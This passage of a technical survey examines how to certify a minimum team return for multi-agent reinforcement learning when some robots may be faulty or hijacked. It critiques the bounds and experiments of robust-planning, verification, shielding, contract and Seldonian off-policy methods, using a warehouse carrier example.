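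If the fault can move, the planner learns nothing from past results. If the fault moves after the carrier is named and its move can depend on that name, it always hits the carrier, so the team earns nothing. If its move can't depend on the name, a randomly drawn carrier avoids the fault two thirds of the time, so the team earns $10 \times 2/3 \approx 6.67$ on average.

### A fixed coalition that nobody can identify

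For most certificates, the relevant case is a fixed but unknown coalition. The backup for a given $B$ does not cover this case, because the planner cannot choose a different policy for each possible coalition. The problem is also not rectangular, because a coalition that includes robot 1 in one round must include it in every round.

One way to restore rectangularity is to let the coalition change at every step. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of coalitions the certificate allows, and define

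$$L_h(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{B \in \mathcal{C}}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R + L_{h+1}(S') \,\big|\, s, (a_{-B}, u)\big], \qquad L_{H+1}(s) = 0$$

A fixed coalition is a moving coalition that happens never to move. Every attack available to it is therefore among the attacks this recursion considers, so the result can only be too low. Knowing who is Byzantine, on the other hand, can only help the team. If $W_B(\pi)$ is the guaranteed return of policy $\pi$ against coalition $B$, and $v_B$ is the best guarantee when the planner knows $B$, then

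$$L_1(s_1) \;\le\; \max_{\pi} \min_{B \in \mathcal{C}} W_B(\pi) \;\le\; \min_{B \in \mathcal{C}} v_B$$

where $s_1$ is the initial state. In the carrier task, the three quantities are 0, 9.67 and 10, so the lower bound is valid but vacuous. The gap disappears when one policy works whoever is hijacked, as with three robots that all lift the same crate.

A designer can tighten the lower bound by adding a list of suspects to the state. The list contains every coalition that could have produced what the team has seen, and the attacker may switch only among coalitions still on it. The true coalition is always on the list, so the bound remains valid. In the carrier task, let $L_t$ be the guarantee with $t$ rounds left and all three robots under suspicion. The carrier can either drop the shelf, after which the other $t-1$ rounds are safe, or deliver it and stay under suspicion:

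$$L_t = \min(t-1,\; 1 + L_{t-1}), \qquad L_0 = 0$$

This gives $L_t = t-1$, so the guarantee over ten rounds is 9. The drawback is that the number of possible lists doubles with every coalition added to $\mathcal{C}$.

Certifying one chosen policy is usually easier than searching for the best one. With the policy fixed, the designer drops the maximum from the backup, adds the policy's memory to the state, and runs the calculation once for each coalition. For the policy that names robot 1 until it fails and then names robot 2, the result is 9 if robot 1 is faulty and 10 if either of the others is. The certificate is the lowest result, 9.

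### What the computation requires

All these calculations require the probability of every outcome of every joint action, including actions a healthy team never takes. Records of normal operation do not show, for example, what happens when one robot rams another. A designer who relies on a simulator must allow for its errors. Without a model, the team would have to learn the guarantee from feedback, which is much harder.

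The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten robots with five actions each have $5^{10}$ joint actions, or about 9.8 million. If any two robots may be Byzantine, there are 45 possible coalitions. Smaller coalitions need no separate check, because a Byzantine member may choose to follow its instructions. The backup then requires about 440 million expected outcomes for each state and step. On the 11×10 warehouse grid, ten robots can be placed and oriented in more than $10^{26}$ ways, not counting the positions of the shelves.

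Exact calculation is therefore realistic only for very small teams or simplified models. The carrier task is simplified, because it treats a whole delivery as one action. A certificate based on such a model also needs a proof that a hijacked robot can do no more harm than the model allows. If a faulty robot can block the honest carrier's path, the guarantee of 9 no longer holds.

The calculation also assumes a central planner that sees the full state. For robots that act on their own observations, the value from the backup is an upper limit, and their actual guarantee may be much lower. To find it, the designer must evaluate the policies the robots use.

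### Uncertain transition probabilities

Huang, Cao and Wang (2021), in *Robust optimal policies for team Markov games*, apply the same mathematics to a team whose members are all honest but whose model of the environment may be wrong. They assume a finite set of possible transition laws for each state and joint action, again with the rectangular property. A central controller computes the policy with the highest worst-case return and sends each member its part.

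Their result, like Sun and Wang's, concerns a value, so it can serve as a certificate. A designer can fit a Byzantine coalition into their model by listing the law that each replacement would produce. The reward in their model depends on the planned action and the next state, so the next state would also have to record what the robots actually delivered.

The useful addition is an allowance for approximate calculation. When there are too many states for exact backups, their algorithm still returns a policy whose worst-case return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, provided that each backup is accurate to within

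$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^2\, \epsilon}{2(1+\gamma)}$$

For rewards up to 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 1% of the maximum return, the permitted error is about 0.00026 on a scale of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 0.000025 on a scale of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The error must stay below this limit in every state, which nobody can establish for a neural network by checking a sample of states. (Huang and colleagues also state that the approximate values converge to the exact optimum. With a fixed error, their argument shows only that the values come close to it, which is enough for the $\epsilon$ guarantee.)

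*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to neural networks and decentralized execution. It uses value factorization, a common form of centralized training in which each agent learns values for its own actions and training combines them into a value for the team. The aim is for the agents to produce the best joint action when each picks its own best action. Qu and colleagues show that this can fail if each agent prepares for its own worst case. For example, one robot might plan for a blocked left aisle while its teammate plans for a blocked right aisle. The paper therefore defines every agent's values with respect to the same environment, the one that is worst for the team.

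They prove that the resulting team value is a lower bound on the best return possible in the real environment if that environment belongs to the uncertainty set. A certificate needs the same bound for the robust policy, which also follows from the rectangular property. Both bounds apply to the exact values, which the trained networks only approximate, and no theorem limits the approximation error. The size of the uncertainty set comes from trial runs in two other environments, so nothing proves that the set contains the environment in which the team will operate.

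The experiments do show a benefit. Qu and colleagues simulated heating and cooling in buildings, and changed the climate and season after training. The average normalized return rose from 0.44 to 0.63 with the simplest form of factorization, and from 0.65 to 0.73 with the most elaborate. In StarCraft II, a combat game, the win rate first rose and then fell as they enlarged the uncertainty set.

These uncertainty sets suit small modelling errors much better than Byzantine members. One of them allows the environment to jump to any state with probability $\rho$ at each step. If the worst state yields no further reward, the backup multiplies all future value by $1-\rho$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the highest guaranteed return falls from 100 to about 9. A hijacked robot that drives forward when told to wait changes the next state with certainty, so the set would need $\rho = 1$ to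 include it. The backup would then multiply all future value by zero. Sun and Wang's sets avoid this problem because they contain only outcomes that the coalition's actions can produce.

### Beliefs about who is Byzantine

The Bayesian-game method of Li and colleagues uses probabilities for which agents are Byzantine instead of taking the worst case over coalitions. The carrier task shows why Li and colleagues want agents to update these probabilities. Suppose each robot is equally likely to be the faulty one. A planner that never updates this belief gives every robot a 2/3 probability of being honest, even after watching one drop a shelf. If it keeps naming the same robot, its expected return is 6.67. A planner that updates switches robots after the first failure and has an expected return of 9.67.

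Li and colleagues call the solution that uses updated beliefs an *ex interim* equilibrium, and the one that uses only the initial odds an *ex ante* equilibrium. They prove that both exist when the sets of agents, states, observations and actions are finite and policies do not change over time, though the equilibrium policies may have to be random.

The existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee a minimum return, since two crate robots that both carry parcels are already in equilibrium. A designer would still have to compute the worst-case return of the specific equilibrium policies.

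Li and colleagues also prove that training converges to an equilibrium, but under demanding conditions. Training must visit every combination of state, action and type infinitely often, and a globally stable equilibrium must exist. The ratio of the healthy agents' learning rate to the attacker's must also shrink to zero.

The deep-learning version departs from this theory. An agent must know the other agents' policies to update its beliefs exactly, and a deployed agent doesn't, so a recurrent neural network estimates the beliefs. The learning rates also stay constant. Giving the attacker a much higher rate made training unstable, so Li and colleagues updated the attacker every round and the healthy agents every fifth or tenth round. They argue that this preserves the proof, but the proof requires the ratio of the healthy agents' learning speed to the attacker's to shrink to zero, and here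 it is fixed.

The remaining evidence is experimental. After training, Li and colleagues froze the team and trained a new attacker against each member in turn. In a simple matrix game, a foraging task and StarCraft II, the team earned close to the maximum possible under attack. But a trained attacker may miss the worst attack, so the measured return is an upper limit on the guaranteed return. The attackers also had less power than a real intruder might. In the foraging task, Li and colleagues turned off collisions because an attacker could otherwise block its teammates for the rest of the episode. A real robot could block others in a warehouse aisle. In StarCraft II, the rules prevented the attacker from shooting its allies.

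### Corrupted messages during training

Some methods described as Byzantine-resilient protect training but give no guarantee about harmful actions afterward. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) study agents that learn without a central computer. Each agent has a private reward and exchanges estimates with its neighbours to learn what is good for the whole team. An attacker can alter or block up to $F$ transmissions at each time step.

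Lee and Panagou defend against the attacker by sending redundant copies of each message. Each agent sends its message to its neighbours, which relay it to their own neighbours, so a receiver can compare copies that arrived by different routes. If three copies arrive and the attacker can corrupt only one transmission, the two copies that agree are genuine. They prove that if the network has enough such routes, training converges to the same result as it would without an attack. Earlier methods guaranteed only that it would end up near that result. The required network property is also practical to check, whereas the condition behind many earlier guarantees becomes intractable to check for large networks.

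The proof covers agents that estimate values as weighted sums of fixed features. Lee and Panagou also tried neural networks in a task where robots hold a formation, but the theorem does not cover the networks.

More importantly for a certificate, they assume that every agent cooperates and follows the protocol, so only the messages can be corrupt. They adopt this weaker threat because earlier work showed that learning the optimal policy is generally impossible when the agents themselves may be Byzantine. Their theorem therefore gives no guarantee on the return if an intruder takes over a robot after training. In the carrier task, a faulty carrier could still lose a shelf even if the planner had learned its policy from perfectly protected messages. Sun and Wang point out that filtering messages cannot undo the harm done by an executed action.

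## Certifying trained neural network policies

To run the calculations in the previous section on a deployed team, the designer has to know what each robot does in every situation. A trained neural network outputs an action for every input, but there are usually far too many inputs to list. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish two kinds of proof about such networks. A step-wise proof concerns a single decision, for example that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never drives forward, even if its sensor readings are slightly off. A multi-step proof concerns how the policy and its surroundings behave over time, for example that no run ends in a collision.

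Most of the tools the survey compares check one step at a time. Even this single-step problem is NP-hard, so exact methods can take time exponential in the network's size. Faster methods compute outer bounds on the network's output and sometimes fail to confirm a property that is true. A certificate on team return must cover many steps, and a policy that passes a single-step check everywhere can still fail over a long episode as small errors build up.

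### Voting over noisy observations

Randomized smoothing, first developed for classifiers, needs no access to the network's internals. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) adapted it to teams in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, they make 10,000 copies of every agent's observation and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each copy. The network picks an action for each copy, and the agent takes the most common action.

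If someone shifts the true observation slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much. Let $p_A$ be a lower confidence limit on the share of votes for the most frequent action, and $p_B$ an upper limit on the share for the runner-up. The winning action then stays the same for every shift of length up to the certified radius

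$$d = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.13. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the observations harder to act on. The radius for the whole team at that step is the smallest one among its members.

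The certificate applies to the smoothed policy, not the trained network. It therefore holds only if the robots run the voting procedure in operation, which takes thousands of network evaluations per decision.

### From stable actions to a bound on reward

If the environment involved no chance, stable actions at every step would fix the whole episode and therefore the team's reward. But some votes are too close to certify, so Mu and colleagues use tree search. When an agent's leading action fails the test, the search tries both that action and the runner-up, and follows every resulting branch. The lowest total reward on any branch is the bound. If the leading actions of four agents fail the test at one step, that step alone creates 16 branches, so the search abandons a branch once its reward exceeds the lowest total found so far. This shortcut is valid only if rewards are never negative.

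The main experiments used two small grid games, Checkers with two agents and Switch with four. The teams learned by value factorization, using either VDN, which adds the agents' individual values, or QMIX, which combines them with another network.

| Team | Agents | Noise $\sigma$ | Certified radius | Certified reward | Reward under a simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers | 2 | 0.03 | 0.0117 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
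| QMIX, Checkers | 2 | 0.03 | 0.0144 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| VDN, Switch | 4 | 0.03 | 0.0147 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| VDN, Switch | 4 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch | 4 | 0.03 | 0.0173 | −20 | −20 |

No guaranteed reward can exceed the reward under an attack, so the bounds are tight wherever the last two columns agree. The bound of −20 is as tight as the others, but it only shows that a poor policy will not get worse.

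The search does not fully handle close votes. When an agent is undecided, the search computes the radius from the combined vote share of the top two actions. This guarantees that the two together keep at least half the votes, but a third action can still win with 40% if they get 30% each. To rule this out, their combined share would have to stay above two thirds. The search also simulates only one outcome of each joint action, so the bound does not cover environments with random events.

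### Two hundred tests

Each radius depends on a statistical estimate, which Mu and colleagues allow to be wrong with probability up to 0.01. Four agents over 50 steps need 200 such estimates. The union bound caps the probability of at least one error at the sum of the individual probabilities, $200 \times 0.01 = 2$, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If the errors are independent and each has probability 0.01, the probability of at least one is about 87%.

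Mu and colleagues respond with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the decisions that pass. If 150 decisions pass at a rate of 1%, one or two may well be wrong. This is acceptable when describing how stable a policy generally is, but a lower bound on return needs every decision along the way to be right, because one wrong action can lead to states the search never visited. Mu and colleagues apply the procedure only across the agents within a step, and their tree search tests each decision separately at the 1% level.

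The method also multiplies each test's p-value by the agent's importance. The p-value is the probability of such a one-sided vote if the action's true share were below half. Importance is the estimated team value of the agent's current action minus the average value of its possible actions, with the teammates' actions held constant. An unimportant agent therefore passes on weaker evidence. With an importance of 0.1, a p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.005 and passes at the 1% level. The product is no longer a p-value, so the usual error guarantee doesn't apply. It also depends on the units of reward, so measuring reward in cents instead of dollars could change which decisions pass.

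The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Mu and colleagues consider it too conservative, but with 10,000 samples it reduces the certified radius only slightly. In the tree search the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so a radius of 0.0117 at $\sigma = 0.03$ means that the least stable decision had a certified vote share $p$ of about 65%. Correcting for 200 tests would reduce that radius to about 0.011, and correcting for a million, as a large search tree might require, would reduce it to about 0.010. Either correction would give 99% confidence that all the estimates are correct.

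### A small radius and a new partner

Suppose a warehouse robot's observation includes positions across 11 columns, scaled from 0 to 1. Neighbouring columns are then 0.1 apart, so a radius of 0.0117 covers an error of about an eighth of a cell. This is useful protection against sensor noise, but a new teammate standing one cell away from where its predecessor would have stood changes the observation by far more than the radius.

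The partner set here contains only the original policies, acting on slightly wrong observations. This has little to do with replacement, as the lever game shows. Its players observe nothing, so observation noise of any size leaves a trained pair's score unchanged, but replacing one player with a stranger who follows a different convention still reduces the score to 0.

### Voting over subsets of messages

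When teammates exchange messages, a false message can differ from the truth by any amount. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) therefore assumes a limit on the number of false messages instead of on the size of their errors. In a team of $N$ agents, each agent receives $N-1$ messages, of which up to $C$ may be false, and it doesn't know which ones. $C$ must be less than half of $N-1$.

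During training, the agent learns to act on $k$ messages drawn at random. In operation, it works out an action for every possible subset of $k$ messages and takes the one with the most votes. False messages can influence only the subsets that contain them. If the winning action has more votes than there are such subsets,

$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

then at least one subset of purely honest messages voted for it. In a team of ten with $k=2$ and $C=2$, there are 36 pairs of messages, of which 21 are honest and 15 contain a false one. An action with 16 votes therefore has the support of at least one honest pair.

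However, an action can win with the support of only one honest pair. An attacker that controls all 15 tainted votes can add them to that pair's vote, and the action wins with 16 votes if the other 20 honest pairs are divided enough that no rival action gets more than 15. The guarantee on return is therefore weak. The agent is only certain to earn what it could earn without an attack if it happened to draw the least helpful messages at every step. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating this minimum by running the agent during training, but random draws would almost never reveal it. If one pair in 36 recommends a harmful action at each of ten steps, the chance of drawing that pair every time is less than one in a quadrillion. An attacker can cause the same sequence of harmful actions in every episode if the other honest pairs disagree enough.

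The vote condition must also hold at every step. The agent can check it during operation to warn of violations, but a certificate issued before deployment would need a proof that the condition will always hold.

For continuous actions such as speeds, the agent takes the median over all subsets. This keeps the action within the range that honest messages recommend, provided more than half the subsets are honest. The loss in return is then at most

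$$\frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ limit how much rewards and next-state probabilities vary within that range, and $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. This has the same form as the bounds for swapped members, and it grows with the horizon in the same way. With $\epsilon_R = 0.025$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.075$, it is 7 out of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 745 out of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

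The method did much better in tests than these bounds suggest. Sun and colleagues tried it with nine agents searching for food and with ten agents managing inventories. In each test, one agent, the victim, received the false messages. With one or two false messages per step, the victim's reward stayed close to what it was without an attack. Agents without the defence, including some that had trained against attackers, sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored messages.

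The proof assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies, so it does not cover harmful physical actions, which require the worst-case calculations for overwritten actions in the previous section. A broken robot that stops transmitting counts as one of the $C$ faulty sources, and the vote can tolerate its silence, but voting does not stop the robot from blocking the aisle.

### Recurrent networks, decision trees and logic

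Agents with limited views often use recurrent networks, which summarize the past in a set of numbers called a hidden state, so the same observation can lead to different actions depending on that state. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) estimate how often a policy chooses a wrong action across the hidden states it could plausibly have. They record hidden states during training and use them to train a classifier that recognizes feasible ones. They then sample hidden states at random, keep those the classifier accepts, and count how many lead to a wrong action.

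In their team task, two agents have to push a box together, and both should push when they stand in front of it. On a 20×20 grid, the estimated violation rate for the worse agent was 1.73%, with a margin of 2.12 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true rate could be as high as 3.85%. The probability that at least one agent fails to push could be up to twice that, or 7.7%. These rates are shares of hidden states, not of time in operation, and the team may spend much of its time in the states where an agent fails to push.

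Each agent's check is separate, so its teammate affects it only through the histories that occurred in training. An unfamiliar partner would produce different histories, and the classifier might reject the hidden states they lead to.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) replaces the neural network with a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that ends in an action, because a tree is easier to analyse. The drones cooperate to reach three targets on a 20×20 grid, and the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. A model checker, which computes the probability of stated events in a formal model, then evaluated 18 properties, of which a team of five drones met 16. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the permitted 1%. One of the two failures was that the team reached all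 three targets in only 43.8% of episodes, below the required 50%.

These figures apply to the trees. To extend them to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal prove that the collision probability can rise by at most the disagreement rate times the number of steps. With 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps, this bound is 4.2, which they acknowledge is vacuous. It also seems to count only one drone's disagreements, and the same argument gives 21 for five drones. Even for one drone, keeping the total collision probability below 1% would require the tree to match the network in about 99.997% of decisions.

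The model also approximates teammates. The full team has too many states to check at once, so the model checker examines two drones at a time and treats the others as random processes, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 trial runs. If each pair's collision probability is correct, the sum over all pairs is a valid upper limit for the team. Farooq and Iqbal put the error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points over the 21 pairs in a team of seven. This maximum error alone exceeds the 1% threshold, although they describe the total as still well below it.

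Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their bounds are conservative, and they rely on simulation to connect the trees to the networks. Drones controlled by the networks collided in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes, which is good evidence about drones flying with the teammates they trained with. For a stricter result, they propose replacing estimated probabilities with intervals, which they expect would raise the collision figure to about 0.8%.

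Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for much worse teammates. They study a logic, similar to the one behind PRISM-games, for stating what a coalition can achieve whatever everyone else does, and they require each claim to hold even if the transition probabilities are slightly wrong. In their example, two companies share a river and each decides whether to treat its wastewater. If only one does, the river's quality is equally likely to go up or down, so one company alone can guarantee an improvement with probability 0.5. If every probability may be off by 0.05, this falls to 0.45, while the two companies together can still guarantee an improvement with probability 0.95.

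The logic can therefore express guarantees for teams with Byzantine members, but like the PRISM-games formulas, it concerns whether a good strategy exists, not whether a trained network follows one. Berthon and colleagues study how hard such claims are to check, but they don't provide a program that checks them. No algorithm can decide all of the claims under partial observation with unlimited memory, and bounding the memory makes the problem decidable but still hard. Their formal definition also examines each perturbed system separately, which would let the coalition use a different strategy for each, whereas a certificate needs one strategy that works in all of them.

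| Method | Property | Largest team described here | Treatment of teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Team reward under small observation noise | 4 | Unchanged policies |
| Sun and colleagues | One agent's reward when some messages are false | 10 | Fixed policies, two false messages per step |
| Marzari and Marchesini | Share of hidden states that lead to a wrong action | 2 | As they behaved in training |
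| Farooq and Iqbal | Probability of collisions and other events | 7 | Random processes fitted to trial runs |
| Berthon and colleagues | Ability of a coalition to reach a goal | 2 | Any behaviour |

### When separate checks add up

Checking agents one at a time takes much less computation than checking a team, but Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini list it as an open question when such checks suffice for team safety. They clearly suffice if the team's requirement is just that every agent meets its own requirement. They may not rule out collisions, though. Even if each robot provably never enters an occupied cell, two robots can still collide by entering the same empty cell at the same moment.

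Assume-guarantee reasoning makes the dependence between members explicit. The notation $\langle A \rangle\, C\, \langle G \rangle$ means that component $C$ guarantees $G$ as long as assumption $A$ holds. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to shields, which are filters that block any action from which an agent could no longer be sure of staying safe. For three agents, the rule is

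$$\langle \text{true} \rangle\, C_1\, \langle G_1 \rangle, \quad \langle G_1 \rangle\, C_2\, \langle G_2 \rangle, \quad \langle G_2 \rangle\, C_3\, \langle \phi \rangle \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \langle \text{true} \rangle\, C_1 \parallel C_2 \parallel C_3\, \langle \phi \rangle$$

where $C_1 \parallel C_2 \parallel C_3$ is the three agents running together and $\phi$ is the team's safety requirement. The first agent needs no assumption, and each of the others relies only on a guarantee that the proof has already established.

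Their example is a line of ten cars. Each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the one in front, and sees only that gap and the two cars' speeds. Without assumptions about the other cars, a car in the middle cannot have a shield, because it cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, and after a crash it stands still and can no longer control the gap ahead. The solution is to start with the last car, which has nobody behind it and so can guarantee not to hit the car in front. That car can then assume it will not be hit, which makes its own shield possible, and so on up the line. In their two case studies, computing a shield for each agent took seconds, compared with hours for a single shield covering the whole team.

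This also covers some changes of membership, because a shield works for any policy that runs behind it. An operator can install a new policy in the fourth car without repeating the proof, provided the car still handles as the model assumes. The partner set contains every policy that acts through the shield. But if an intruder disables the shield on the third car, the fourth car's assumption fails, and the guarantees further up the line may fail with it. Safety also does not guarantee any level of return, since warehouse robots can avoid collisions by never moving and so deliver no shelves.

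The order of the proof matters because circular assumptions can make every guarantee true without any agent completing its task. If two robots meet at a crossing and each guarantees to cross once the other has crossed, both guarantees hold even if neither robot ever moves. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) does let two agents rely on each other, each assuming that the other meets its specification with a stated probability. This is safe in that setting because each agent's probability of success depends only on its own policy. If each succeeds with probability at least 0.99, the union bound ensures that both succeed with probability at least 0.98.

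### Contracts for interchangeable members

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) use the same idea for completing tasks. Their algorithm splits a team task into subtasks and writes a contract for each, with a time limit, a required probability of success and rules for coordinating with the other subtasks. Because a contract isn't tied to a particular agent, any member that meets it can take over the subtask while the others keep their policies.

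Contracts of this kind can yield a certified lower bound on expected return. Suppose a task consists of ten subtasks in a row, each covered by a contract, and whichever agent holds the contract completes the subtask with probability at least 0.99, whatever happened before. The team then finishes the task with probability at least $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. If finishing earns 1 and no reward is negative, the expected return is at least 0.90 for every team whose members meet their contracts.

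The condition "whatever happened before" requires a newcomer to succeed from every situation in which its predecessors might leave the task, including situations that only another newcomer would create. Klukas and Neary estimate success from evaluation runs, which cover only the situations that came up. Their teams succeeded in every final evaluation, across three benchmarks with five training runs each, but this does not prove that they would succeed from every possible situation. The next section discusses how much confidence such runs can justify.

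The theory also assumes that every agent has an idle policy, under which it does not interfere with agents that are still working. This holds in the main example, a maze in which three chess pieces open gates for each other, because several pieces can stand on the same square. It often fails in a warehouse, where a robot that has finished its subtask or broken down still takes up a cell. If that cell is in a narrow aisle, the next robot may be unable to fulfil its contract, however good its policy is.

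## Checking a guarantee with logged data and adversarial tests

The teams that Klukas and Neary trained succeeded in every final evaluation. How well such results support a guarantee depends on how the designer chose the runs. If the designer draws partners at random, the results put a statistical limit on the average return with partners drawn that way. If the designer instead searches the partner set for a partner with whom the team does badly, the guaranteed return can be no higher than the team's return with that partner. A single return below the guaranteed level refutes the guarantee, but failing to find one does not rule out a lower return with an untested partner.

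### Three hundred runs without a failure

Suppose a test draws a new partner at random for each of 300 episodes and the team never fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 5% when $p$ is about 0.0099, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is below 1%. For $n$ episodes without a failure, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$, known as the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

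If every successful episode earns at least 8 and no reward is negative, the 300 runs also support an expected return of at least $0.99 \times 8 = 7.92$. When returns vary more widely but stay between 0 and $M$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the expected return: the sample average minus $M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, with confidence $1-\delta$. With 300 runs and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is about 7% of $M$.

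The draws have to be independent. Thirty episodes with each of ten partners also make 300 episodes, but they contain only ten draws of a partner. Even if the team always failed with 26% of all partners, there would still be a 5% chance that the test included none of them.

The limit also applies only to the distribution from which the test partners were drawn. A type that makes up one partner in 10,000 has a 97% chance of being absent from 300 draws. If no kind of partner is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most five times the limit, or 5%. There is no such limit if deployment includes a kind of partner that the test could never draw, such as an intruder who can choose a behaviour that makes the team fail.

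### Estimating a new policy from old records

Testing a new policy can be expensive or dangerous, and an operator may already have thousands of records of an older one. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) uses such records to choose a policy for one agent among teammates it does not control. The method builds on Seldonian optimization, a framework that Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019. Under this framework, an algorithm may return a solution only if the solution meets stated requirements with a stated confidence.

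The designer supplies the log, the policies that produced it, a set of candidate policies and a list of policies the teammates might follow. Each requirement sets a minimum for some expected quantity, such as the return or the level of agreement between agents, and has a permitted error probability $\delta$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Split the log in two. From the first part, estimate the transition probabilities and find the listed policy that best fits each teammate's recorded actions.
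2. Use this model to predict how each candidate would perform.
3. Correct the predictions with the second part of the log, which gives one estimate per episode.
4. Compute a lower confidence limit on the mean of these estimates. With $\ell$ candidates, each limit has a permitted error of $\delta/\ell$, so that all of them hold together with confidence $1-\delta$.
5. Keep the candidates whose limits meet every requirement and return the one with the highest estimated return. If none qualifies, return "No Solution".

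The third step needs care because the log comes from a different policy. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each episode's result by the ratio of the probabilities that the new and old policies would take the recorded actions:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

In the two-robot crate task, suppose the logged robot lifted half the time and its partner lifted 60% of the time, independently. To evaluate a policy that always lifts, episodes in which the robot lifted get a weight of 2 and the others get 0. The weighted average return is $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 0.6$, which is correct. Over ten crates, the robot lifts every time in only one logged episode in 1,024, which gets a weight of 1,024. The estimate is still correct on average, but it depends almost entirely on a few rare episodes.

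The doubly robust estimate reduces this problem by starting from the model's predictions and weighting only their errors:

$$\hat\rho = \sum_t \gamma^t \left[\, w_t\big(g_t - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big) + w_{t-1}\hat V(s_t)\right]$$

Here $g_t$ is the quantity of interest at step $t$, $w_t$ is the weight up to that step (1 before the first step), and $a_t$ is the controlled agent's action. $\hat V$ is the model's prediction for the candidate from a given state, and $\hat Q$ is the model's prediction after the recorded action. With one crate and a model that wrongly predicts 0.55 for lifting, the average is still 0.6, but the variance falls from 0.84 to 0.48. A poor model, or a teammate matched to the wrong listed policy, loosens the confidence limit but doesn't bias the estimate.

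### How reliable the confidence limits are

Zorzi and colleagues compare two formulas for the fourth step. An empirical Bernstein inequality holds for any number of episodes but is conservative. Student's t gives a tighter limit but requires the estimates to be approximately normal, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold for a finite log.

The paper's use of the Bernstein inequality has a gap. The inequality requires estimates that are never negative, so the paper adds a constant to each one, but the proof that this constant is large enough assumes that weights never exceed 1. In the ten-crate example, weights reach 1,024. With a model that predicts 0.55 per lift and no discounting, an episode in which the robot attempts every lift and always fails has an estimate of about −1,120, and the constant adds only 210. A designer can repair the proof by basing the constant on the largest possible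 weight, but this makes the limit much looser. The two larger experiments also restrict the estimates to a plausible range, which reduces the variance, but raising very low estimates can push the average above its true value.

The first experiment uses Chain World, a game in which three agents advance along ten states only when all choose the same one of two actions. The requirement concerned how often the agents agreed, with a permitted error of 15%. A baseline that skipped the confidence check picked an unreliable policy 10% to 25% of the time, depending on the size of the log, while the Seldonian method never picked one. With Student's t and only 20 episodes, it returned a policy about a quarter of the time and "No Solution" otherwise.

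In a version of Blackjack with a teammate, the method needed about 5,000 episodes before it regularly returned policies. It occasionally returned a bad policy when it used Student's t with very small logs, but did not when it used the Bernstein inequality.

The test closest to certifying return used Level-Based Foraging, where two players collect food that may require their combined strength. The method had to guarantee a minimum expected return, with a permitted error rate of 5%. It needed at least 5,000 logged episodes to produce policies consistently. With 10,000 episodes and Student's t, it produced a reliable policy about 75% of the time and never produced an unreliable one. But there were only 30 runs for each log size. With no errors in 30 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 9.5%, so the experiment alone cannot confirm that the method met the 5% target.

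The logged behavior must also be varied enough. In Blackjack and foraging, logs from policies that acted at random less than 30% of the time rarely led to a solution. Few warehouse operators would let a robot act at random 30% of the time just to collect data.

### Why a swap voids the limit

The weight $w$ contains only the controlled agent's probabilities. The full ratio also contains the teammates' probabilities. These cancel only if the teammates' action probabilities do not depend on the controlled agent's policy and do not change between data collection and use. Zorzi and colleagues assume both conditions, and kept the teammates the same throughout their experiments.

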